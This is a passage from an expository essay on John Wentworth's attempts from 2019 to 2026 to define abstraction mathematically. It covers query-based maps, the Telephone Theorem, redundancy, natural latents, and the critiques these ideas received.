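# What an abstraction is mathematically: John Wentworth's search for a definition, 2019 to 2026

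## The 2019 request, and the first answer: a smaller map that still answers questions

Abstraction means replacing a detailed description of something with a simpler one that still serves some purposes. A weather report gives one temperature for a whole city. A subway diagram keeps the order of the stations and drops the curves of the track. Programmers and mathematicians have exact definitions for their own cases, but there is no agreed definition for rough descriptions of physical things. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has been looking for one since 2019. He has tried several, including the natural latent, which he developed with David Lorell. The definitions differ even on what kind of mathematical object an abstraction is.

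### Agents inside the world they model

The search started from a problem about agents. Most theories of rational choice put the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. The player gets information from the screen and acts through the buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call such agents "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that has to be larger than the environment it reasons about. An embedded agent, such as a person or a robot, is part of its world. It is made of the same stuff as everything around it, and events in the world can alter or break it.

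An embedded agent's model of the world (the map) also has to fit inside the agent, which is itself a small part of the world (the territory). A sheet of paper can't hold the position of every atom in the streets of New York, let alone every arrangement those atoms might have had, as textbook Bayesian reasoning would require. So the map must leave things out. Wentworth allows an exception for territories with enough symmetry to have a perfect compressed copy, but he doubts that it covers many real systems.

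From this, Wentworth concluded that abstraction should be studied first. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (August 2019) claims that most problems of embedded agents reduce to problems of abstraction. If every model available to such an agent omits most of the world, then a theory of how the agent should make decisions or improve itself depends on an account of what a model can omit and still be useful. Wentworth offered this as an intuition and did not try to prove it.

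### Some vocabulary

The definitions that followed use a few terms from programming and information theory. A type signature specifies the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. For example, an averaging function takes a list of numbers and returns one number. A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each, such as the roll X of a fair die. Its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. For the die, this is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

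Suppose somebody reports only whether the roll was even, and call this report Y. Three rolls remain possible, so the remaining uncertainty, H(X | Y), is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), which here is exactly 1 bit. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model includes to explain observations, as the unknown bias of a coin explains a long run of heads.

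### What the 2019 post asked for

Wentworth's working idea was that an abstraction throws away information about a system but still allows reliable predictions about some aspects of it. A gas has an enormous number of particles, but a physicist who knows only how many there are, their average energy and the volume of the container can still predict the pressure very precisely. Similarly, a street map of New York omits potholes, water mains and the width of the streets. Someone who wants the distance from Times Square to the Met can still turn that into a question about two symbols and a scale, and the answer will hold for the real streets.

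These predictions don't have to be perfect. On a computer chip, 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero, but noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output. Wentworth regarded the exact abstractions of mathematics and programming as an unusual case of this fuzzier kind of abstraction.

The post then worked through the known problems of embedded agents and collected what a theory of abstraction would have to provide for each. The demands come to seven:

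1. Given a map, characterise the queries (questions about the territory) that it can answer reliably.
2. Say which territories, and which classes of queries, allow a map much smaller than the territory. The world is full of things with bark, branches and leaves, for instance, and they are alike enough for one compact idea of a tree to cover them.
3. Characterise the processes that produce reliable maps. Nobody can draw a street map in an apartment with the blinds down.
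4. Translate queries between territory and map, and between one map and another. A builder who wants to dig needs the street map and the water-main map together.
5. Make counterfactuals on the map correspond to counterfactuals in the territory. An agent deciding whether to drop an apple has to ask what would happen if it did, even when it can work out from its own program that it won't.
6. Keep the whole theory computable, including the methods for recognising other agents and their maps in the territory. For alignment this matters a good deal, because an AI system that is to help people must first pick them out of the physical world.
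7. Handle maps that contain themselves, and agents that have to find their own computations on the map.

The last demand is the hardest. If a traffic map recommends the emptiest road to everybody, that road fills up and the map becomes wrong. Its makers would do better to recommend several routes at random, in proportions that leave no driver with a reason to switch. Wentworth hoped that a theory of ordinary maps, which don't appear in their own territory, would explain what such a map maximises.

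Demski doubted this in the comments, worrying that self-reference may change the "kind of thing" a belief is. If no statement refers to itself, it is enough for statements to be true or false. Self-referential paradoxes make it attractive to use other logics or probabilities, and "probability" may then cover two different things, ignorance about a fact and a fact that an agent must treat as random because it depends on what the agent believes. Demski suspected that self-reference could change abstraction in the same way, in which case a definition built for ordinary maps might have the wrong type signature. Demski granted that the ordinary case might still lead to the right notion, but objected that it permits many tempting simplifications that the self-referential case would rule out.

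Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem but still expected the answer to look like probability, under some interpretation that nobody had yet found. He argued from a puzzle in which someone rolls two dice, looks at them, and then tries to forget their sum while remembering as much else as possible. The pair carries 5.17 bits and the sum accounts for 3.27 of them, so at most 1.90 bits can survive. Another commenter found a procedure that reaches this limit. For each of the eleven possible sums, the person writes down a random pair with that sum, then replaces the pair whose sum matches the real roll with the roll itself. A later reader of the list learns nothing about the sum, but could pick out the exact roll if told the sum. So forgetting one thing while keeping as much else as possible takes random choices even when nothing refers to itself. Wentworth took this as a sign that a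 theory of discarding information would lead to the key pieces anyway. The puzzle is suggestive at best, since it doesn't show whether this randomness is the same as the traffic map's.

Demski and Wentworth also disagreed about where to begin. Demski saw an agent as something that learns over time, and thought that no single decision of a limited reasoner is simply correct. Wentworth wanted to understand the single decision first, and pointed out that people knew what cats want long before they knew anything about evolution.

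### Territory and queries in, map out

The first formal definition came in December 2019, in *What is Abstraction?*, which opens a series of posts called *Abstraction 2020*. (The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for the work.) Wentworth repeated it almost word for word in June 2020 in *Public Static*, a tidier summary of the series. It takes a detailed model X of the territory and a class Q of queries. The abstract model keeps exactly the information that bears on the queries and drops the rest, and one can write it as the list of all the answers:

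M(X) = { P(q | X) : q in Q }

For every query q, the map holds the probability of q given the full state of the territory. Any map that answers all the queries must contain at least this information. Real maps store it more compactly and also include irrelevant information, such as the positions of the atoms in the paper. In this definition, abstraction is a function that takes a territory and a class of queries and returns a reduced map.

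Suppose the territory X is ten light switches, each independently on or off with equal chance, so that X has 10 bits of entropy. The queries are "are at least k switches on?" for k from 1 to 10. Together, the ten answers are equivalent to the number N of switches that are on, which has about 2.7 bits of entropy. A map that stores only N omits about 7.3 of the 10 bits but is still enough to answer every query without error.

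This definition doesn't account for the computation needed to make or use a map. A commenter on the December post asked whether a map would still be an abstraction if it were encrypted with a key that could be found only by solving a very hard computational problem. By the formula it would, because the encryption leaves the mutual information between map and territory unchanged. Wentworth answered that the posts had left out limits on computation, and he expected that a computationally limited version of probability theory would exclude the encrypted map. Under the August post, another commenter had recalled results from the theory of games with hidden information, where finding a near-optimal abstraction of a game typically takes at least as much computation as nearly solving the whole game. The commenter expected the same to hold for abstractions in general, and so thought each requirement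 on the list should include the condition that the map be practical to compute.

### Who chooses the queries?

Wentworth saw a worse problem in the December post and called it "cheating". If the queries can be chosen freely, anything is an abstraction of anything. The obvious query class for a street map is everything that one can work out from the map, but any other map can be justified the same way. Suppose we reduce the ten switches to a single bit, which records whether switches 2 and 7 are in the same position. The bit isn't a useful summary of the switches, but the definition allows it because it perfectly answers the query "are switches 2 and 7 in the same position?" In general, for any function f of the territory, if the queries are all questions about the value of f, then f(X) is the minimal map.

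Wentworth replied that some maps can answer many queries. In a gas, for example, a few initial values are enough to predict almost any later large-scale measurement. Wentworth called such cases natural abstractions, meaning large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information, and held that they depend on the territory, not on who is asking.

A commenter tested this with an artificial concept, DNA strings whose MD5 hash is a prime number. (MD5 turns any text into a large, random-looking number.) The concept is well defined, and it would be useful to anyone who had connected a detector for such strings to something important. A reply in the thread said that the concept helps with hardly any goals, whereas writing DNA as a string of four symbols helps with a great many.

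That seems right, but "large" can't just mean a large number of queries. The count N has eleven possible values, so it answers 2¹¹ = 2,048 different yes-or-no questions about the switches. If we shuffle the 1,024 settings of the switches arbitrarily and then take the count, this scrambled count also has eleven possible values and 2.7 bits of entropy, and it answers 2,048 questions of its own. The probabilities of the switches are no reason to prefer either count. If the plain count is the natural one, the reason must be how the switches connect to other things, such as the electricity bill or the brightness of the room.

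One way to restrict the queries is to allow only questions about interventions, and Wentworth's later research focused mainly on these. Requiring the map to stay accurate under every possible intervention is too strict for much of physics. For example, a model of a flowing liquid fails if somebody pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner of it. *Public Static* has a milder requirement, in which the intervention sets the fine details to a state picked at random from those that fit the large-scale change.

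Interventions are also central to a rival definition from causal modelling. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines an abstraction as a mapping from the states of a detailed causal model to those of a coarse one, such that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then making the matching intervention. In one example, 99 voters who respond to two advertisements become three group totals. The definition tests a mapping between two given models, so the modeller has to find the coarse model some other way. The field is unsettled. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, mappings of unlimited complexity can match any neural network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, which is the cheating problem again. In *Causal and Compositional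 Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) bring several competing notions under one formalism but find no consensus on which suits which situation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty measures of whether an abstraction is valid on ten systems, and found that only causal measures that also checked the variables outside the mapping were reliable.

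By June 2020 Wentworth had added a practical objection to the query definition. A map is useful only if there is an efficient way to tell which queries it supports, and working out each query in the full territory defeats the purpose of having a map. *Public Static* therefore uses the layout of the territory to choose the queries, which are the questions about whatever is far away.

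## Information that survives at a distance, and information stored many times over

In Wentworth's second definition, an abstraction of a system is the information about it that is still relevant far away. For example, someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can choose the last few streets in Los Angeles without knowing the first few turns in San Francisco. All that matters by then is when the car left San Francisco and on which highway.

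Let X be the detailed state of the system and Y the state of everything far from it. A summary f(X) is sufficient if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), so that the full state predicts Y no better than the summary does. The abstraction is the smallest sufficient summary. The queries are all the questions about Y, so nobody has to pick them by hand, as the first definition required. But this definition needs a joint probability distribution over the system and its surroundings, and some notion of distance.

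The distance can also be in time. In the gas from the 2019 post, every collision between molecules amplifies uncertainty about their velocities. After a short while, only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are still useful for prediction, even to a much cleverer observer.

### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line and it usually comes out garbled. Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) models the physical world this way. The heat of a toaster reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through many layers of air, and the toaster affects each layer only through the layer before it. In the notation used here, M₀ is the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on are the layers.

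Information about M₀ can't increase along such a chain, because each layer gets it only from the layer before. In symbols, I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ). Since it also can't fall below zero, it must level off if it starts out finite, and far enough along the chain each step loses almost nothing.

If a step loses no information about the original message, the two layers must give the same probabilities for it: P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁). The left side is a function of one layer and the right side is a function of the next, so this distribution passes between them unchanged. It also contains everything that either layer reveals about M₀. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. The theorem is that, in the limit of a long chain, only such conserved quantities carry information.

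Take a message of two independent random bits. At each step the first bit is copied perfectly, while the second has a 0.1 chance of flipping. After n steps the second bit is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, which gives these amounts of surviving information:

| Steps | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.008 bits |

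After ten steps the second bit is wrong 44.6% of the time, so it is little better than a coin toss. By this definition, the abstraction of the two-bit message is its first bit.

The constraint has to be exact only in the limit, which leaves a loophole. Suppose somebody cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The average length in one generation never exactly equals the average in the next, but the two get closer and closer, because each generation has twice as many errors to average out. The variances of the successive changes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the average length in even a very late generation is typically within about 1 cm of the original. With only one string per generation, there would be no averaging,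 and the typical error would be 10 cm after a hundred generations and would keep growing.

### Redundancy instead of distance

In February 2022 Wentworth based a separate definition on this repetition, in which an abstraction is information that one can recover from many separate parts of a system. Someone who doesn't know what pencils are made of can find out from almost any pencil, and can then apply the answer to almost any other. Likewise, one can work out how fast a whole gear is spinning from any small patch of it.

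The formal test starts with variables X₁, X₂, ... and their joint distribution, and resamples them one at a time for a long time. Each step discards one variable's value and draws a new value from its distribution given all the others. The abstraction is the most informative function F(X) whose value never changes during this process.

For example, let one variable be a coin toss and the other a written record of it. If the record is always right, redrawing each variable from the other always reproduces the original result, so the information survives forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing a mismatch, and after a hundred rounds practically no information about the original toss remains. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. They normally want the influence of the starting point to fade quickly, whereas Wentworth was interested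 in the information about it that persists.

Resampling connects to the Telephone Theorem because information that travels far can be computed from each layer separately. If one layer is redrawn, the others still hold that information, and the new value has to agree with them. So resampling preserves everything that any chain of layers transmits in the limit. Wentworth concluded that distant parts of the system are independent given F(X).

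The new definition gives a single summary, F(X), that works for every notion of distance. The Telephone Theorem gives a different summary for each way of arranging the layers, such as outwards from the toaster or forwards in time, and F(X) contains them all. The new definition also covers pencils, which have no useful arrangement in space. It takes a joint distribution over a list of variables and returns a function of those variables.

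Numbers fit the idea of redundant information less well. A commenter pointed out that the rug, sweater and bottle on a bedroom floor are three things, but nobody could learn that by examining only one of them. The number three might be redundant across many sets of three objects, but then someone has to decide what counts as a set.

A more technical difficulty is that resampling a finite system usually erases all information in the end. If a stick is measured 10,000 times with an error of about 1 mm each time, each round of resampling moves the average of the measurements by roughly 0.01 mm. After a hundred rounds the average is still close to the stick's length, but after 10,000 rounds it has drifted by about 1 mm, and it keeps drifting. To get information that is conserved exactly, Wentworth had to assume infinitely many variables. He left it to any interested mathematician to work out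 how to take the limits.

### What small summaries imply about a distribution

Even a small summary may be hard to use if the probabilities associated with it are complicated. A theorem from the 1930s gave Wentworth some hope that they would be simple. To estimate the bias of a coin, a statistician needs only the number of flips and the number of heads. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), the sum of the samples and the sum of their squares are enough, however many samples there are.

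The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which *KPD is a weak obstruction* restates, is that such fixed-size summaries exist only for exponential families, provided that the range of possible values doesn't depend on the unknown parameter. These are distributions of the form

P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

where θ is the unknown parameter and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The data x and the parameter θ interact only through g(x), so the total of g(x) over all the samples is the summary. The condition on the range is needed. If the samples are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest sample is a perfectly good one-number summary, though this distribution is not an exponential family.

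The original theorem concerns independent samples from one distribution. Wentworth's generalisation (2021) requires only that each variable interacts directly with few others. If D numbers contain all the information that the variables carry about θ, then most of the variables must follow the exponential form. When each variable has at most k neighbours, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so a ten-number summary of a million variables allows fewer than 360 exceptions. A program could then store a short list of features and weights instead of a huge table of probabilities.

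The theorem assumes that a small summary exists. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit working on AI risk), told Wentworth that this was exactly what he wanted explained. Even if only a few facts travel far, a few numbers may not be enough to summarise what the data reveal about them. For example, the Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, has a single unknown centre, but no summary of fixed size captures everything a sample reveals about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap that he had kept overlooking. He had also hoped to show that redundant information always leads to the exponential form, but his proof turned out to be wrong, and by early 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

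### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that different minds will use the same abstractions, and none of this mathematics implies it. In slides for the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, Wentworth's version was that most human concepts are summaries of information relevant far away, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on roughly the same ones. The hypothesis matters for alignment because an AI system that shared human concepts would be easier to understand and instruct.

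The evidence is mixed. People often pick up a new concept from one or two examples, which would be hard if every way of grouping things were equally plausible. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features. But networks trained on the same algebra tasks learned different representations, even with the same architecture and data order.

The hypothesis also requires the summaries to be much smaller than the systems they describe. In 2022 Wentworth considered this "basically proven", with some loopholes remaining. In a long review of his work in March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the Telephone Theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary and holds just as well for a chain that copies everything. If both bits of the message above were copied perfectly, the "summary" would be the whole message. Wentworth conceded that he had been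 overexcited. He had assumed that conserved quantities would generally be few, as they tend to be in physics.

Soares, whose review appeared twelve days later, doubted the claim about convergence. He expected there would be a great many natural abstractions if the definition was loose enough to include things like windows, and he thought a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used.

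### Objections to the research programme

Soares shared the aim and liked many of Wentworth's intuitions, but found the technical ideas oversold. By his account, Wentworth would make an ambitious claim in English and say he had mathematics to support it, but the mathematics would turn out to be only suggestive. One reader, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, didn't feel misled, because Wentworth had always described the results as tentative. Soares replied that he had heard the same caveats and still thought the results oversold. Wentworth granted that he and Soares had talked when his own opinion of the mathematics was at a peak, but doubted that this explained the whole disagreement.

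Chan, Lang and Jenner had similar complaints about rigour. They wrote full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which nobody had done in the year and a half since Wentworth posted his sketches. They couldn't do the same for redundant information because the arguments were still too informal. Wentworth told them that one supporting proof, meant to show that resampling preserves the pattern of local interactions, was incorrect.

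They were also worried by the lack of experiments. Wentworth had started developing much of this theory to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, but two years later he had published no major test. He had tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and basically failed. A more local version worked quite well on a network that generates images, but he hadn't written up either attempt.

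The disagreement about relevance to alignment was milder. Wentworth argues that people value things like apples and music, not arrangements of particles, so a theory of values needs an account of what such high-level things are. The critics found this plausible but noted that the same reasoning would make probability theory wait for measure theory, its modern foundation, when people did plenty of useful probability without it. They also thought interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, was already making progress on whether networks share human concepts. Wentworth replied that this work succeeds with small circuits, such as those that detect edges in an image, but fails as the circuits get bigger.

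His general defence was that he was trying to find the right definitions quickly, and that careful proofs about the wrong ones would be wasted effort. One of the critics answered that more precision would help him find the right ones sooner. The critic has a point, since two of Wentworth's proofs failed and at least one of those failures changed his mind about what was true. But Wentworth does too, since he moved on from the resampling definition within two years and would soon have set aside a complete formal theory of it.

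### Objections to the definitions

The objections to the definitions themselves would stand even if every proof were perfect. One is that the result depends on how somebody divides the system into variables. Suppose that two particles on a line are equally likely to be at (−3, −1), (−1, −3), (1, 3) or (3, 1). Each position determines the other, so all 2 bits of information are redundant. But a physicist might equally well describe the particles by their midpoint, which is −2 or 2, and the difference between their positions, which is also −2 or 2. These two quantities are independent, so now nothing is redundant. (The numbers are a simple case of an example that Chan, Lang and Jenner gave.)

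Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred division, because interactions are local. He argued that variables mixing several distant patches of space make little sense, and that how one describes each patch internally doesn't matter. A critic replied that it is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and that this description mixes all of them. Many small local changes of description can also add up to a global one. This looks like a new form of the 2019 problem of who chooses the queries. Locality narrows the choice a good deal, but nobody has shown that it fully determines the choice.

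Too much information also counts as redundant when variables are resampled one at a time. If ten unrelated coin tosses are each recorded twice, the result of every toss survives resampling, even though the collection has no interesting overall summary. The obvious fix is to resample several variables at once, but that requires choosing how many.

The definitions, like the query definition with its encrypted map, also ignore how information is encoded. Two minds could hold the same information in forms that neither could translate in practice, which would defeat much of the purpose of shared abstractions. Wentworth agreed and said he was already working mainly on this problem. It was still on his list of open problems in the 2025 update of *The Plan*, his yearly research overview.

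Soares considered the reliance on infinite limits fatal, and Chan, Lang and Jenner listed it among several important gaps. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would discard it. In the two-bit example, a listener one step along the chain has more than half a bit of information about the noisy bit and could use it, but the theorem applies only to the far end. Soares also objected that there are only finitely many windows in the world. He had constructed a case in which the shared information in the infinite system differed from the value that ever larger finite systems approached, so a result about the infinite case may not be even roughly true of a large finite one.

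Wentworth fully accepted this objection and added that the finite case had been harder than he expected. In May 2023 he proposed a new foundation to replace the Telephone Theorem in *The Lightcone Theorem*. At the end of that year he and Lorell published *Natural Latents: The Math*, where they wrote that a good treatment of approximation had been "a major piece missing previously". Wentworth and Lorell (2025) showed in *Natural Latents* that the theorems about their replacement, the natural latent, still hold when its conditions are only approximately true.

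## Natural latents: all and only the shared information

A natural latent is a variable that captures everything two parts of a system have in common, and nothing else. For example, either of two well-separated chunks of gas in one container is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by examining the other. Wentworth and Lorell turned these two properties into a definition in 2023. The definition works with as few as two parts and tolerates small errors, so it doesn't need infinite limits.

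### The two conditions

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two parts (the observables) and Λ the candidate latent. The mediation condition is

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε

For someone who knows Λ, each observable carries at most ε bits about the other. The redundancy condition has two forms. The 2023 form is

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

Someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other. A latent can pass this test and still contain random noise that has nothing to do with either observable, so Wentworth and Lorell call it a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic form, from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), is stronger:

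H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here each observable on its own nearly fixes the value of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell used this form in their 2025 paper.

For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ take ten values each, which gives a ten-by-ten grid of combinations. The probability is spread evenly over two five-by-five blocks, so low values of X₁ always go with low values of X₂, and high with high. Each observable has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of entropy. Learning the other one reveals the block and leaves log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so they share exactly 1 bit. Four candidates for Λ give these errors, in bits:

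| Candidate | Mediation error | Larger redundancy error, stochastic | Larger redundancy error, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ itself | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Block label and an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The block label passes every test. X₁ accounts for the whole connection but carries 2.32 bits that X₂ lacks, while a constant carries nothing extra but leaves the shared bit unexplained. The label with a coin flip passes only the stochastic test, because neither observable reveals how the coin landed. (Whether a stochastic natural latent always guarantees a deterministic one is a harder question.)

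Mathematically, a latent is a new random variable Λ, defined by a rule P(Λ | X₁, X₂) that gives the probability of each value of Λ for each state of the observables. Given a joint distribution already divided into observables, the definition of a natural latent tests whether a candidate Λ qualifies, but it doesn't provide a way to find candidates.

### More than two observables

With observables X₁ to Xₙ, mediation means that all of them are independent given Λ. Redundancy can be strong or weak. Strong redundancy requires each observable alone to approximately determine Λ, so that H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i. The colour of a bike is strongly redundant across the patches of a photograph that show its frame. Weak redundancy requires only that all the observables but one together approximately determine Λ, whichever one is left out.

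A die of unknown bias needs weak redundancy. One roll reveals little about the bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate as the full set. But the error bounds Wentworth and Lorell proved for weak redundancy get worse as the number of observables grows. They recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 and treating each batch as one observable.

The exact tally of the rolls can't replace the bias as the latent. Someone who knows the tally and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll with certainty, so the tally violates both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes with natural latents tend to be of this kind. The count N of the ten light switches that illustrated the query definition isn't a natural latent either, although it was the right map for the chosen queries. The switches are independent, so they share no information and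 a constant is enough as their latent.

### The central theorem

The main result of the 2025 paper is that any latent that mediates between the observables determines any latent that is redundant across them. The mediator carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, so it must include anything that can be learned from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose Λ has mediation error ε_med, and a second latent Λ′ has deterministic redundancy errors H(Λ′ | X₁) ≤ ε₁ and H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε₂. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ splits into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it wouldn't:

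H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most ε₁, since knowing Λ as well as X₁ can't increase uncertainty. To bound the other term, add X₂ to Λ′, which can only increase the information about X₁, and apply the chain rule:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε₂

Adding the two gives H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂. If both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, this bound is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, the constant in the paper.

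Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the general formula, the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits, but the sharper sum lowers this to 0.058 because one of the redundancy errors is zero.

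A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant latent. It is the smallest variable that explains the whole connection between the two sides, and the largest that one can determine from either side alone. Two deterministic natural latents over the same observables determine each other, up to approximation error.

The stochastic version of the theorem is weaker. It says that the mediator contains whatever the redundant latent reveals about the observables, and it also requires the two latents to be related only through the observables. Suppose X₁, X₂ and Λ are three independent coin flips, and Λ′ records whether Λ matches X₁. Then Λ mediates and Λ′ passes the stochastic redundancy test, but someone who knows Λ can work out X₁ from Λ′.

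### What it guarantees for two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, and each latent satisfies mediation. If Alice's is a deterministic natural latent, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whatever his model turns out to be and even if his latent is far more detailed. In the block example, if Bob's latent is X₁ itself, he can work out Alice's block label from it.

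The conditions are also necessary. X₁ is always a mediator, because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂, and X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. Bob could use either as his latent, so a latent guaranteed to be a function of his must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Mediation has to be assumed for Alice's latent, because a constant is a function of anything. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) applies the same argument to many observables by letting Bob's latent be all of them but one, which gives weak redundancy.

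The conditions are necessary to guarantee translation for every possible Bob, including one whose only "concept" is a raw observation. If Alice knows that Bob is a person with ordinary concepts, a latent that fails the conditions may still translate well.

The theorem comes closer than any earlier result to the translation between maps sought in the 2019 post. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to check which of their concepts will carry over into a future theory, as Newtonian gravity did into general relativity. They also expect natural latents to be common in minds that learn. A system that predicts one part of the world from another through a narrow channel benefits from keeping the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with losing any one input benefits from tracking what is redundant. These arguments are intuitive, and nobody has proved them for any learning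 process.

The guarantee also ignores computation, as the earlier definitions did. One reviewer of the 2023 post imagined a mind with so much computing power that it replaces the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of types of tree. That mind still contains the information, but finding "tree" inside it may take a lot of work.

### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that common value. Even a little noise can break these conditions. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh flip replaces the copy. X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits of information, but a function of X₁ is certain to equal a function of X₂ only if both functions are constant.

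*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects natural latents to two measures from the 1970s. Gács and Körner measured the largest variable that two people can each compute with certainty from their own observation. Wyner measured the least information that a variable must carry to make the observations independent. The mutual information lies between these two measures, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. For a coin flip and a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits.

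So in practice everything depends on how small the errors can be. A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), derives an identity that holds for any latent and any pair of observables:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors. The right side is the number of bits the latent carries beyond the shared information, plus the number of bits of shared information it fails to explain. With the 10% record, only 0.531 bits are shared, but a latent that explains all of them must carry at least 0.873 bits, so its redundancy errors add up to at least 0.342 bits.

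For two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ, a latent with no mediation error has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for one of them. This minimum approaches half a bit as the quantities become identical, but drops to zero when they are exactly identical. Allowing some mediation error can reduce the larger of the two errors to about a fifth of a bit at best.

Whether a fraction of a bit matters depends on how much information the latent carries. The stick from the previous section was measured 10,000 times, each time with an error of about 1 mm. If its length could have been anything within a one-metre range, two halves of the measurements share about 13.6 bits. When Λ is the length to the nearest millimetre, either half leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about Λ (the redundancy error), but the halves still share 3.6 bits that Λ omits (the mediation error).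 When Λ is the length to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, the redundancy error rises to about 0.37 bits and the mediation error falls to 0.75 bits.

By the theorem, any exact mediator then determines this 13.3-bit latent to within about three quarters of a bit. This guarantee is useful, and it holds for a finite set of measurements, where endless resampling would have erased everything. It is much less useful for the 10% record, because if Λ is the coin flip itself, the theorem allows up to 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a 1-bit latent. For two single flips of a coin of unknown bias, no latent comes close to satisfying both conditions, because two flips are too few to identify the bias.

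### Agents who don't predict alike

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that their natural latents can be very different if they don't. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the strings are unrelated, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to X₂ being a copy of X₁. Bob reverses these probabilities. On average, telling Alice's distribution from Bob's would take only about 50 bits of evidence. Yet an almost perfect natural latent is a constant for Alice and the entire million-bit string for Bob.

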